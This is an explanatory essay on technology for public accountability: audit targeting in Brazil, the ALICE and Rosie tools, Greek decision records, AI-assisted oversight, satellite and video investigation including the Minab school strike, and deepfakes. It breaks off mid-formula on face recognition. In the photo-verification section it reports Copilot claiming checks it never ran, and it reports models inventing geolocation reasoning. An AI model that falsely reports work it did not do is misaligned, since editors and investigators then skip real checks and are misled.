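Brazil has unusually good data on corruption because it chose which towns to audit at random rather than on suspicion. In 2003 the federal comptroller's office (CGU) began selecting municipalities by lottery, 50 to 60 at a time. It sent 10 to 15 auditors to each for a couple of weeks to inspect how officials had spent federal money. In more than four out of ten, the auditors found serious irregularities such as rigged tenders or inflated invoices.

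Ash, Galletta and Giommoni (2021), in *A Machine Learning Approach to Analyze and Support Anti-Corruption Policy*, tested whether a program could predict from the published budgets where the auditors would find corruption. They collected up to 797 budget items a year, from farmland tax to civil servants' travel allowances, for the country's 5,563 municipalities from 2001 to 2012, and matched them with the results of the first 29 lotteries. They used gradient boosting, which combines many decision trees. Each tree makes a prediction from the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether spending on transport exceeds a certain sum. The program adds trees one at a time, and each new tree corrects some of the earlier trees' errors. The researchers split the audited budgets into five parts, trained the program on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until every part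 had served as the test.

The program's predictions were right 72 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for always answering "not corrupt." In their online appendix, Ash and colleagues report that 72 percent of the cases the program flagged as corrupt were corrupt, and that it caught 56 percent of all corrupt cases.

An audit agency only needs to choose well which towns to visit, so the researchers simulated auditing those with the highest predicted risk. The CGU had audited about 203 municipalities a year, and 47 percent of those audits found corruption. Among the 203 riskiest municipalities, the share would have been 86 percent, or about 174 corrupt municipalities instead of 95. The CGU could also have found as many corrupt municipalities as it did with only 111 audits. The journal version, which Ash, Galletta and Giommoni published in 2025, also reports that targeting would find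 almost twice as many.

A corrupt municipality's chance of being audited in any one year would rise from 3.7 to 6.7 percent, a real improvement that would still leave most corrupt mayors unaudited that year. Even if every such audit led to punishment, the penalty would have to be about 15 times a mayor's gain to deter him, compared with 27 times under the lottery.

The test was also easier than it looks, so the 84 percent accuracy is probably an optimistic estimate. Each municipality appears in the data once per year, so the program could train on a town's 2005 budget and be tested on its 2006 budget, often with the same audit result attached. It may partly have learned to recognize towns. When the researchers kept all of a town's years together, accuracy fell to about 63 percent, not far above the 58 percent it would get by always answering "not corrupt". This harder test is closer to the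 real task, because most Brazilian municipalities had never been audited. Ash and colleagues report that the gain from targeting was statistically the same in this version, which is surprising given how much worse the predictions were.

Politicians would have a different worry, because targeting by risk changed how often each party's mayors were audited, and a governing party could be tempted to adjust the program further in its own favour. As a remedy, the researchers tried ranking the municipalities separately within each of the five largest parties and auditing the same share of each. The hit rate fell only from 86 to 84 percent.

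Some mayors would also learn which budget items raised their risk score and move the money elsewhere. Ash and colleagues therefore want to keep some random audits. These would give even mayors who had learned to evade the program a reason to worry, and would supply new results for retraining it.

A high score is enough reason to send auditors, but it also comes without a specific charge that a mayor could rebut. Of the 454 budget items the program used, only 55 consistently pushed the predicted risk in one direction. For the rest, more spending could raise or lower the risk, depending on the other figures.

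### ALICE and the tenders it stops

Brazil's auditors already use a simpler program, ALICE (a Portuguese acronym for an analyser of tenders, contracts and notices), every day to check new tenders before the government signs a contract. Borges and colleagues describe the CGU's version, which runs 37 automated tests on about 500 tenders a day. Some tests search the text for clauses that shut out competitors. Others check the companies against official databases, such as the register of banned suppliers. One compares prices with what the government has paid before, taking account of quantity and location. ALICE emails the results, and auditors decide whether each alert is right.

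According to Souto (2024), a thesis on ALICE, the CGU started building the tool in 2014 and gave the code in 2016 to the Federal Court of Accounts (TCU), the audit court that helps Congress check the government. The TCU's version runs 23 cross-checks on electronic auction records and looks for banned suppliers, ghost companies and weak competition.

The tool's main advantage is that it lets auditors act before the money is spent. In a CGU preventive audit, a team reads the alerts and picks the risky tenders on the first day. Auditors study them from the second to the fifth day, meet the buyers on the sixth and send a preliminary report on the seventh, the day before the auction. In one early run, from December 2018 to November 2019, auditors examined 38 tenders worth R$4.3 billion and found problems in all but five. Souto reports that buyers revoked eight of them, suspended 14 and corrected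 ten. Because auditors choose which alerts to pursue, this hit rate measures the combined performance of the tool and the auditors, and the tool's own precision may be much lower.

The sums in official accounts of ALICE measure different things. The CGU reports that tenders worth R$11.7 billion received alerts between 2019 and 2023. For 2023 alone, Souto cites R$2.08 billion in purchases that buyers suspended or cancelled after the CGU acted on alerts. Neither figure measures savings, because the first includes any false alarms and a suspended purchase may go ahead later in a better form. At the audit court, Menezes (2022) examined the irregularities ALICE flagged from 2017 to 2020 and estimated that the court had prevented about R$291 million of improper spending, but found that few officials had been held responsible for fraud or corruption as a result.

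That last finding matters a great deal for accountability, because stopping a crooked tender protects public money, but an official who only has to rewrite the notice has lost little and can try again. In the bribery inequality, ALICE raises the chance of discovery, but what the official loses if caught stays small. Some of the people who receive its alerts work in the bodies under audit, so honest buyers can correct their mistakes, but dishonest ones may learn which wording to avoid.

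Both agencies found that alerts are useless if nobody has to act on them. The CGU's use of ALICE declined in 2018 even though the technology worked, because no formal procedure required its departments to use it. At the audit court, auditors complained that alerts flooded their inboxes, and there weren't enough staff to check them all. The CGU has since set up a committee of procurement specialists to review the tests, and it switches off those that perform badly. The court has also used the tool more narrowly. TCU reports that between April 2022 and February 2023 it used ALICE to help review 95 technology tenders worth more than R$6 billion, which is few enough tenders for people to read.

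### Rosie and the congressional expenses

ALICE belongs to the state, but in 2016 three Brazilian friends with programming skills built a tool for outsiders through a project called Operação Serenata de Amor. Members of Congress can claim refunds for meals, fuel, car hire and similar costs, and the receipts are public. The World Bank's *Rosie the Robot* reports that there were more than 20,000 claims a month, which officials processed largely by hand. The friends raised money from 1,286 donors and paid a team of eight for three months to build Rosie, a program that searches for suspicious claims. The lower house does not allow claims for alcohol or other people's meals, so a receipt with beer on it is easy to flag. One claim was for the equivalent of 12 kilograms of food in a single meal. Rosie did not cover the Senate, because its rules were less clear.

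In January 2017 volunteers spent five days checking Rosie's findings one by one. They then sent the lower house 587 requests about 971 refunds and received 62 answers (Odilla and Veloso, 2024, *Citizens and Their Bots That Sniff Corruption*). The small department that handled the claims was overwhelmed and began sending standard replies telling the group to ask the politicians themselves. The group turned to the audit court and prosecutors, and learned that an official inquiry required a loss of at least R$10,000 or R$76,000, depending on the case, which is far more than the price of a questionable lunch.

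One of the founders broke the project's rule against naming politicians and programmed Rosie to post expenses it flagged as suspicious on Twitter, where the account gained almost 40,000 followers. Each post included a request for readers to check the claim. This was better than a flat accusation, but it still made the politician's name public before the checking began. Some politicians apologized and promised to repay money.

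Odilla and Veloso interviewed people from Serenata and an older group, Operação Política Supervisionada (OPS), and found that naming politicians had been both groups' second choice. An official at the audit court had advised the founder of OPS to file many complaints together, because the court would probably shelve a single one. He filed complaints about 20 politicians at once and got them onto national television. In 2021 OPS reported more than R$27 million in suspicious fuel spending. Software is well suited to bundling complaints because it can add up hundreds of small claims that each fall below the threshold.

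Serenata ran short of people and money. By July 2021 it had 155 regular donors, who covered 62 percent of the R$4,500 a month it needed. The founders had moved on, and Open Knowledge Brazil, which took over the project, did not treat Rosie as a priority. It had been easier to raise money to build the program than to keep answering its alerts year after year.

### Asking questions of 71 million Greek decisions

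In Greece, public bodies must publish their administrative decisions, from hiring approvals to payments, on a website called Diavgeia. It holds more than 71 million decisions, mostly as PDF files that few people could search through. Antoniou, Filandrianos and colleagues (2025), in *A Greek Government Decisions Dataset for Public-Sector Analysis and Insight*, downloaded about a million decisions from 2021 and converted them to plain text, which shrank more than a terabyte of files to four gigabytes. They used a fast method that reads the text stored inside each PDF, but it is unreliable because many of the files have faulty encoding, and anyone who uses the dataset inherits the resulting errors.

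The team also built a question-answering system that uses retrieval-augmented generation. A keyword search fetches eight decisions, and a language model uses them to answer the question, citing each decision's official code. Another model wrote 500 test questions, each from a single document. The system answered 66.6 percent correctly, as measured by automatic comparison.

The questions that matter for scrutiny usually involve many documents. The researchers tested 20 such questions by hand, such as how much a given body had spent in total. The system got 14 fully right, three partly right and three wrong. They report an accuracy of 85 percent, but their own formula, which gives half credit for partly right answers, yields 77.5 percent. The system did worst at adding up amounts, scoring 60 percent. Its search step returns only eight documents, which could cover every decision by any of the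 five bodies in this test, since none had more than six in the collection. Aristotle University of Thessaloniki has almost 25,000. For a body of that size, the system would add up eight decisions and might present the result as the total. Newer models won't fix this as long as the search step is limited to eight documents.

Antoniou and colleagues also propose an "AI Public Decision Auditor" that would check decisions as officials publish them. It would look for unusual spending, contradictions with a body's earlier decisions, missing signatures, and bursts of activity before elections. Nobody has built it, and the question-answering test is little evidence of how well it would work. Much of the text on Diavgeia is standard wording, which could help because software can filter out the wording that decisions share and show what is unusual about each one. But the auditor would face the precision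 problem on a huge scale. If it wrongly flagged only 1 percent of a million decisions a year, it would raise 10,000 false alarms.

### Checking records that must stay secret

Published records contain only what the institution chose or had to publish. More revealing material, such as internal emails, complaints and error reports, often includes personal data or real secrets. The institution usually either discloses such a file or withholds it. The computer scientist Andrew Trask and colleagues have developed a framework for a middle option, structured transparency, which lets an overseer learn the answer to an agreed question without seeing all the underlying data. Similarly, an airport sniffer dog can detect explosives in a suitcase without anyone seeing its other contents.

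The framework starts from what goes wrong when people share information in the ordinary way. Whoever receives a file can copy it and use it for something else. It is often hard to share one fact without others that come bundled with it, as when someone proves her age with a card that also shows her address. The sender can edit the file first. Handing everything to a trusted overseer solves some of this but creates a new party that knows even more, and somebody must then watch the overseer. The framework divides the solution into five parts, which for a ministry's road payments might look like this:

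| Part | What it ensures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Nobody reads the records during the analysis | A program compares certificates and deliveries inside a sealed system |
| Output privacy | The answer reveals no more than agreed | The report gives the number of mismatches but no employee's name |
| Input verification | The records are genuine | Each certificate carries the inspector's digital signature |
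| Output verification | The answer came from the agreed program | The system issues a proof of which program ran |
| Flow governance | No single party can change the rules | The ministry and the audit office must both approve a new question |

Earlier automated audits could do only simple checks, such as whether the same name appears on two lists. Language models can do more complex ones, such as comparing an email with a press release.

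Forethought, a research organization that studies how society should prepare for advanced AI, applies the idea to democratic oversight in *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* (2026). In the modest version of its design, an existing oversight body, such as an audit office, asks an institution for its internal data, AI systems search the data for irregularities, and people review the serious ones. Auditors could do much of this with current models and their existing powers.

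In the ambitious version, institutions would routinely deposit their operating records in a secure environment that no person can browse. Software would collect everything the institutions tell the public, including press releases, budgets and regulatory filings. AI systems would compare the public claims with the internal records, look for decisions that broke normal procedure, and investigate apparent mismatches. They would alert a human overseer to any mismatch that was serious and well supported. The environment would release the findings without the underlying records, and the public might see summaries in real time.

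### What it might have caught at the Post Office

Forethought cites the British Post Office scandal as an example of the harm poor oversight can cause. In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu, in its branches. Horizon sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office held the people who ran the branches liable and prosecuted hundreds of them for theft or false accounting, while insisting that the system was reliable. It also claimed for years that nobody outside a branch could change its accounts, although Fujitsu staff could. In 2019 a judge found that faults in Horizon had caused false shortfalls, and in 2024 Parliament overturned the remaining convictions in bulk.

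This case suits the design because the public statements were definite and the contrary evidence was in writing. A system with access to both could have compared the claim about remote access with the records of engineers using it. Forethought believes that the wrongful prosecutions were avoidable. However, Fujitsu kept the log of known errors, so a deposit of the Post Office's own files would have missed some of the best evidence. The rules would have to cover contractors too. Somebody would also have had to act on the alert, and the Post Office, unusually, brought many of the prosecutions itself. Branch managers had been complaining for years, and journalists had taken up their cases by 2009. The Post Office's management might have ignored an automatic alert as it had those complaints, but one sent directly to the criminal courts could have stopped trials.

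Forethought suggests starting much smaller. One pilot it proposes concerns the US Freedom of Information Act, which lets agencies withhold documents for reasons such as national security, personal privacy or the protection of internal deliberations. Requesters can't tell whether an agency is using these exemptions honestly, because they can't see the documents. Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of US federal agencies, already have a legal right to see them. A tool inside an inspector general's secure system could read the withheld documents and assess whether each exemption fits, and only the assessments would leave the system. This is probably the most useful of Forethought's suggestions, because it addresses the refusal at the start of the road case.

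Another suggestion is to test the software on old scandals whose internal documents are now public, such as the emails of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. This would show whether the software can detect a known fraud. To learn how often it raises false alarms, its developers would also need the internal records of ordinary, reasonably honest organizations, which are much harder to get.

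### False deposits and false alarms

An institution that knows software will read its files can change what it puts in them. Forethought concedes that checking an institution that manipulates its deposits, perhaps with AI of its own, is substantially harder than checking a cooperative one. The system can solve part of this problem by computing a hash when an official deposits a record. A hash is a short string of characters that changes if anybody alters even one letter of the record. If outsiders keep the hashes, nobody can secretly rewrite the file after a scandal breaks. But a hash can't show that the record was true when it was deposited, so the false road certificate would also get a valid hash.

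The better defence against false records is to compare records from parties who would all have to tell the same lie. The county's certificate might claim 20 kilometres of asphalt, while the supplier's delivery notes account for only 14. This fails if the supplier joins the scheme, or if officials stop writing things down or move their conversations to private phones. Constant automatic inspection might improve an institution's files without improving its conduct.

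False alarms are more dangerous when the records are secret than when they are public. If a newspaper misreads a published contract, the official can point to the right page. But a department accused of lying on the basis of a secret analysis may be unable to clear its name without disclosing the records that the system is supposed to protect. Forethought proposes a right of rebuttal, in which the accused gives further data to the AI systems. That may correct a simple error, but the accused would still depend on the software that made the mistake. It seems necessary to let a person with security clearance open the disputed records, even though this weakens the promise that no human will browse them.

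Opponents could also use the system to discredit a department unfairly. Every large department makes some false statements by accident. If the system publishes each one in real time, a hostile minister or newspaper can make an ordinary department look crooked. Forethought wants designs that can't be used to ruin a department over normal levels of error. One way would be to publish error rates for all departments together, and to publish individual findings only for serious cases that a person has confirmed.

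### Who would have to agree

Most oversight bodies have no right to a continuous copy of an institution's records, so the ambitious version would probably need new laws. The institutions with the most to lose can lobby against those laws, citing privacy and security concerns that are often valid. Forethought proposes starting with willing oversight bodies that already have access, showing that the tools work, and building support for legislation from there. ALICE followed a similar path, growing from one agency's experiment to use across hundreds of public bodies. But ALICE mostly reads documents that the buyers were already publishing, so few officials had to disclose anything secret.

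Pilots with volunteers are also a poor test of the design, because the institutions that agree to take part are likely to be those with the least to hide. A government that is trying to escape control can refuse the pilot or remove the overseer. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in a single night. If their offices had contained such a tool, their successors could have used it or switched it off.

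A secure environment holding a government's internal records would also be worth seizing, because whoever controlled it could search for disloyal officials as easily as for false invoices. The danger is greatest in the ambitious version, which collects the most data and relies on the fewest people. Splitting the records among several bodies, and requiring a court or the parliamentary opposition to approve each new kind of question, would make the system slower and more expensive, but the added protection is probably worth it for records of this kind.

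## Investigating with photographs, video and satellite images

A government can keep its files secret, but it has much less control over what a bystander films or a commercial satellite photographs. Open-source investigation means establishing facts from publicly or commercially available material like this. Malachy Browne, a co-founder of the visual investigations team at The New York Times, began in this field at Storyful, a Dublin company that checked videos of the 2011 Arab Spring for newsrooms. He told the Reuters Institute in 2026 that investigators first have to establish whether a reported event happened. After that, they can ask exactly what happened and who did it.

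### Place, time and sequence

Geolocation means working out from a picture where the photographer stood. Radu Casapu was the 2025 world champion of GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess where Google Street View images were taken. He explained one of his guesses to Georgia Tech, where he is a student. A house with white walls and a red hipped roof suggested Spain or Portugal, and trees that looked like eucalyptus pointed to northern Portugal or to Galicia, in north-western Spain. The signposts were wide and flat, which is common in Spain but not in Portugal, so he chose Galicia.

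An investigator usually needs to know exactly where a video was filmed, not just the region. Suppose a video shows a water tower directly in front of a minaret. The camera must have been on the straight line that passes through both on a satellite image. If a chimney in the same video lines up with the corner of a warehouse, they give a second line, and the camera was where the two lines cross.

Shadows give the time of day. If an object of height h casts a shadow of length s on level ground, then

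tan a = h / s

where a is the sun's angle above the horizon. A six-metre lamp post with a six-metre shadow means that the sun stood at 45 degrees. On a known date in a known place, this happens at most twice, once before noon and once after, and the direction of the shadow shows which. Direction alone is often enough, and an investigator can work it out from a satellite image without knowing how tall anything is.

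Investigators put several videos in order by looking for the same explosion or column of smoke from different angles. Satellite pictures show the earliest and latest times that damage could have happened. If a roof is whole in Monday's picture and has a hole in Thursday's, the damage happened between the two.

None of this requires AI, but AI can help investigators find the right place to compare with a video, which can otherwise take days. It can also help with some questions that involve far more pictures than anybody could look through.

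### Asking a model where a photo was taken

Bellingcat, an investigative group known for this kind of work, tested language models on geolocation in June 2025. It gave 20 models 25 of its own unpublished holiday photos, so that no model could find the pictures online. The photos came from every continent and ranged from cities to remote countryside. According to the forum post *Saturday OSINT Special!*, the prompt was "Where was this photo taken?" Bellingcat scored the 500 answers from 0, for no attempt, to 10, for a specific and correct place such as a neighbourhood or a trail. As a control, it ran the same photos through Google Lens, an image-search tool that many investigators already used.

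*AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (The Map Room, 2025) notes that a few ChatGPT models were slightly better than Google Lens at working out where a photo was taken, and that all the other models were worse than Lens. OpenAI's o4-mini-high did best. The Gemini and Claude models of the time often identified only the continent.

Bellingcat's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* describes a second round of tests in August 2025, which left out five photos that the group had published since the first. Google's AI Mode came first. It was the only model to identify a seafront hotel with a Ferris wheel behind it as being in Noordwijk, in the Netherlands. Many older models had placed it in Scheveningen, another Dutch resort, whose Ferris wheel stands on a pier. Two versions of the newly released GPT-5 placed it in France. GPT-5 did worse overall than o4-mini-high, which OpenAI had just withdrawn,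 so investigators lost the better tool. Most of the models made something up at least once.

The ranking was based on only 20 or 25 holiday photos, so a different set might have changed it. The type of picture also matters. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared 25 models and found that they did badly on generic street scenes.

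The models in both studies are now out of date. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested newer models on 6,000 photos from the photo-sharing site Flickr. The models had no search tools or hidden location data. The table comes from *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (September 2026) and includes top GeoGuessr players for comparison.

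| Model or group | Median error | Answers within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 km | 23.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47 km | 23.1% |
| GeoGuessr Champion Division | 151 km | not reported |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 385 km | 16.7% |

The comparison with people is rough because the players could move around in Street View scenes. The models probably didn't get their scores by remembering the Flickr pictures, since they did about as well on photos newer than their training data. Anthropic presents the results as a warning about surveillance, because the same skill can be used to locate a dissident from a holiday photo.

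Half of the best model's answers were off by more than 37 kilometres, and a circle with that radius covers about 4,300 square kilometres. Narrowing the search to an area that size is a great help to an investigator who started with the whole world, but somebody still has to find the street.

Investigators also need reasons that other people can check, and the models are weaker at giving them. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) compared the models' explanations with those that Casapu and two other top players wrote for how they placed scenes from a set of 500. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right country for 91 percent of the scenes, while the three players scored between 90 and 97 percent. An automated judge rated how closely each explanation matched an expert's, from 0 to 100. The experts' explanations scored only about 57 against each other, because two people often pick different clues.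 The best model, GPT-4.1, scored 44. Small open-weight models scored 22 to 29, hardly better than the 18 scored by a model that was told the location but never saw the picture.

James Hays, one of the researchers, suspects that the models recognize a country at once and then produce evidence to fit, some of it real and some invented. Because the explanation may be partly invented, an investigator can't use it to verify an answer, but she can compare the suggested place with satellite images. Bellingcat's founder, Eliot Higgins, quoted by Willison (2025), likened the change to replacing a hand whisk with an electric one. The work goes faster, but the investigator still has to check the result.

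### Asking a model whether a photo is real

Verifying a news photo also requires finding out when it was taken, who took it and whether it is genuine. In 2025 the Tow Center at Columbia University asked seven chatbots these questions about ten pictures by professional photojournalists. Only 14 of 280 answers correctly identified the place, date and photographer, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos*. GPT-5 did best, with just over a quarter of its answers fully correct.

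A fact-checker could have found the answers fairly quickly with a reverse image search, which compares colours, shapes and textures with those of pictures already online. Most of the chatbots instead described the picture in words and searched for those words. A description such as "partially collapsed ceiling in kitchen" could apply to either an earthquake in Morocco or the shelling of Kharkiv. Grok misidentified a picture of a flood in Valencia as Venice because somebody in it wore a "Venice Beach" shirt.

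Every model also labeled at least one real photo as AI-generated, and o4-mini-high mislabeled six of the ten. Copilot gave the most troubling answer, about a picture of an earthquake in Myanmar. It falsely claimed to have read the file's metadata, run several image searches and consulted copyright records, and concluded that one John Smith had taken the picture in Moscow. Newer models are likely to score better on these tasks, but an invented record of checks is more dangerous than a wrong answer because it may persuade an editor to skip the real checks.

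### Searching more pictures than anyone can look at

AI is more reliable when investigators know what an object looks like and want to find every example in a large area. In December 2023 Robin Stein and colleagues at The New York Times investigated whether Israel had dropped 2,000-pound bombs in the part of southern Gaza where it had told civilians to go for safety. Their software scanned satellite images and flagged more than 1,600 possible craters. Reporters checked each one themselves, threw out shadows, water towers and craters from earlier fighting, and measured the rest. Using some drone footage as well, they identified 208 craters about 12 metres wide or more, the size that such bombs leave.

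The same approach can show what companies are doing at sea. Many large ships broadcast their identity and position by radio, through a system called AIS that helps to prevent collisions. A captain who doesn't want anyone to know where he is fishing can switch it off. Global Fishing Watch, a non-profit organization, therefore looks for the ships themselves. Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024), in *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, used radar images of coastal waters around the world from 2017 to 2021. Radar works at night and through cloud, and a steel hull shows up as a bright spot on a dark sea. The analysis had four steps:

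1. A conventional program marked spots that were much brighter than the water around them.
2. A neural network, which had learned from ships of known size, discarded noise and estimated each ship's length.
3. A second network judged from the ship's size and surroundings whether it was a fishing vessel.
4. A matching program compared each ship with the AIS positions broadcast at that moment.

The researchers found that public tracking systems missed 72 to 76 percent of the world's industrial fishing vessels, many of them around Africa and South and Southeast Asia. The method detected more than 95 percent of ships over 50 metres long and about 80 percent of those between 25 and 50 metres, but a much smaller share of small boats. The second network was correct about 90 percent of the time.

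An untracked ship is not necessarily breaking the law. Many countries don't require every fishing vessel to use AIS, and some track their fleets through private systems. A bright spot also doesn't identify the ship's owner. The map therefore provides leads, like the flagged contracts in Brazil, and it becomes evidence when a rule makes a ship's mere presence suspicious.

UN sanctions adopted in 2017 barred North Korea from selling fishing rights. Park, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Illuminating dark fishing fleets in North Korea*, combined radar, ordinary satellite pictures, night-time lights and AIS ship-tracking signals to look for foreign vessels in the country's waters. They counted more than 900 vessels of Chinese origin in 2017 and more than 700 in 2018, and estimated that these vessels caught squid worth over $440 million. They could show that a foreign fleet was there despite the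 sanctions without identifying each ship.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, while children waited for their parents to collect them. Airwars, a London group that records civilian deaths in war, later identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. Investigators had to work largely from pictures because foreign journalists mostly couldn't enter the country. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that Iran had also shut down the internet and that the families feared retribution if they talked.

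One early rumour held that a stray Iranian missile had destroyed the school. The photo that circulated as proof came from Zanjan, more than 1,000 kilometres away. New Lines Magazine's *Investigation Debunks Claims IRGC Bombed Iranian School* (2026) rejected the rumour two days after the strike. (The IRGC is Iran's Revolutionary Guard, which had a naval base next to the school.)

Satellite images then showed that the school was one of several targets. Human Rights Watch (2026) counted at least eight impact points across the base and the school in a detailed image from March 4. At five of them, the damage suggested that a weapon had come through the roof and exploded inside. A single stray missile could not have done this. Browne and Boxerman (2026), in *Analysis Suggests School Was Hit Amid U.S. Strikes on Iranian Naval Base*, reached a similar conclusion on March 6 and cited officials who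 said US forces were operating in the area.

Older satellite images suggested how the mistake might have happened. In 2013 the school building stood inside the base. By 2016 a fence separated the two, and the school had its own entrances. It had a football pitch by 2017 and pink and blue walls by 2018. As early as March 4, NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026) raised the possibility that the attackers had used outdated targeting information.

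President Trump denied responsibility on March 7, telling reporters, "From what I've seen, that was done by Iran" (Sky News, *New evidence challenges Trump claim about deadly girls school strike*, 2026). The next day an Iranian news agency published a seven-second video of a missile hitting a building on the base. The Associated Press (2026) matched a flat-roofed building, power lines and vehicles in the video with satellite images, and concluded that the camera had been next to the school. Smoke was already rising from the direction of the school. Trevor Ball of Bellingcat identified the missile as a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that only the United States was known to have in this war. Four of the five munitions experts consulted for Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* thought a Tomahawk was likely.

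This still did not show what had hit the school. Later in March, Iran's foreign ministry released two more videos, which Bellingcat's *Two Waves of Bombing* analysed. Bellingcat used sightlines to place the first camera about 2.5 kilometres away, probably at an electricity substation. The video shows at least ten missiles landing within 50 seconds. The fourth struck the area around the school, about 200 metres behind a water tower. A damaged building on the base stood 100 metres from the school, and Bellingcat could not tell from this video which of the two the missile had hit. The second, sharper video shows three Tomahawks hitting a clinic and two other buildings on the base, but the school is out of view.

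Bellingcat then used shadows to separate the two attacks. In Minab at the end of February, shadows point slightly west of north at eleven in the morning and north-east at two in the afternoon. Bellingcat estimated that the first video was filmed between 10:30 and 11:30, and the seven-second one between 13:30 and 14:30. The seven-second video shows one of the same Tomahawk strikes as the second video. Footage of the smouldering school had shadows like those in the first video. The school had therefore been hit in the first wave, at least an hour before the Tomahawks seen clearly on video.

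The case against the United States was incomplete because the identifiable missiles belonged to the second wave, and the school was hit in the first. Iranian media had published photos of Tomahawk fragments that they said came from the school, and The New York Times matched a contract number on one fragment to a contract for the missile, but Bellingcat could not verify where the fragments had been found. The most plausible explanation was that the same military had attacked the compound twice in one day. That inference was strong, though a video of a Tomahawk hitting the school would have been stronger evidence.

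Information from inside the US military supplied most of what was still missing. The New York Times reported on March 11 that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible and had pointed to outdated target data, as the satellite images had suggested a week earlier. A US official told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified the building as a school as much as seven years before the strike, but that the people who developed targets never learned of it, which satellite images could not have shown. In July, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relayed a CNN report in which a source described the cause as "obviously old info".

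The inquiry remained unpublished. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported the demand for its release on July 13. In September, a UN fact-finding mission said it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States had carried out the strike. As of November, the Pentagon had still not formally accepted responsibility.

People did almost all of the investigating. Bellingcat's researchers traced sightlines, stitched video frames into a panorama and compared shadows using SunCalc, an ordinary program that calculates the sun's position. Forensic Architecture, a research group at the University of London, used photos from the school's own website to build a 3D model of the building. Samaneh Moafi, its assistant director of research, said her team had checked every room and found no sign of military use. A geolocation model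 would have added little, since the names of the school and town were known within hours. AI may have played a larger part in the strike itself. Officials told Bloomberg in September that overreliance on AI had contributed to the failure, along with gaps in information about the site and cuts to the staff who protect civilians.

### Fake evidence and real evidence dismissed as fake

On May 22, 2023, an AI-generated picture of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on Twitter, helped by an account that posed as a Bloomberg news feed. US share prices dipped briefly. Nick Waters of Bellingcat pointed out that a fence in the picture melted into the crowd barriers, and that nobody else had posted a photo or video of an explosion in one of the busiest parts of Washington's suburbs. Visual errors like the melted fence are becoming less useful as clues because image generators now make fewer of them.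 The absence of other footage is still a useful clue wherever many people can post from their phones, which was not the case in Minab after the internet went down.

Fakes can also look like helpful additions to an investigation, such as an "unmasked" face that an image generator has invented for a masked officer. Sources can be invented too. In 2025 Wired and Business Insider removed articles by Margaux Blanchard, a freelance journalist who apparently did not exist and whose work showed signs of AI. Blanchard had pitched the editor Jacob Furedi a story about a secretive former mining town in Colorado, but he looked for the town and found that it did not exist.

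Fakes also make it easier to deny what is real. When a Fox News reporter mentioned pictures of Tomahawk fragments from Minab in July, Trump replied that the images could be AI-generated, according to the transcript in Democracy Now!'s *Trump Says Images of Bombed Iran School Could Be “AI”*. Some chatbots had already wrongly attributed a genuine photo of the children's graves to other disasters. Legal scholars call the benefit a guilty person gets from such doubts the liar's dividend.

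Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, ran survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults to test whether politicians can win back support by calling a story about their scandal misinformation. The claim won back some support when participants had read about the scandal, but mostly failed when they had watched a video of it. That was encouraging for investigators who work with video, but the researchers collected their data before anyone could make a convincing video by typing a sentence, so the advantage of video may well have shrunk.

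One response to fake pictures is to record a picture's origin when it is taken. Under a technical standard called C2PA, a camera computes a hash of the picture and signs it with a secret key stored in the device. Editing software can add a signed entry for each change, and anyone can later check that the picture matches its record. But a camera will also sign a photo of a fake displayed on a screen, and in September 2025 Nikon revoked its certificates after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign a picture that it hadn't taken. For now, a missing signature is also no reason to think a picture is fake, because many phones don't sign pictures, social media sites often strip the record from the file, and some witnesses would rather not have a file that police could trace to their phone.

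Investigators don't have to trust a source as much when independent evidence corroborates its footage. The Minab videos came from the Iranian government, which had an interest in blaming the United States and released only part of the footage. One video had added annotations and a few frames in the wrong order. Yet the buildings, smoke and damage matched images from American satellites, whose owners had no reason to help Iran. Investigators could still get these images because companies had not yet restricted imagery of the war. A forger would have had to match all of these details as well as the angle of the sun. The number of videos would have been much weaker evidence, because three clips released by one government may all be part of the same deception.

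Browne expects that "visual verification and audio verification are going to become extremely challenging". His team therefore publishes its evidence and reasoning along with its conclusion, so that a sceptical viewer can follow each step. He has found that this also brings in people who know more. If an article shows the water tower and the line drawn through it, for example, a former resident of the town can write in to say that the tower is in the wrong place.

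## Filming and identifying officials

A video can show exactly what an officer did without revealing who he was, if he wore a mask and covered his badge. To hold him accountable, a court or complaints office needs his name or a number that leads to it. Some activists have therefore turned to face recognition, which police in New York and Los Angeles have used on the public since at least 2011, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric tools shift from control to resistance*. It works far better for some searches than for others, and arithmetic explains much of the difference.

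### How a photograph becomes a match

A face recognition program finds the face in a picture, rotates and scales it to a standard position, and uses a neural network to convert it into a list of numbers. Engineers train the network on many photos of each person, until two photos of one person get similar lists and photos of different people do not. To identify an unknown face, the program compares its list with the list for every photo in the gallery, the set of named photos it can search. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and a score above a chosen threshold counts as a match.

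A high threshold reduces false matches but can miss the right person when the photo is dark or shows the face from the side. The false-match rate, f, is the chance that photos of two different people score above the threshold. If the person in the picture is not in the gallery at all, the chance of at least one false match among N photos is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^N

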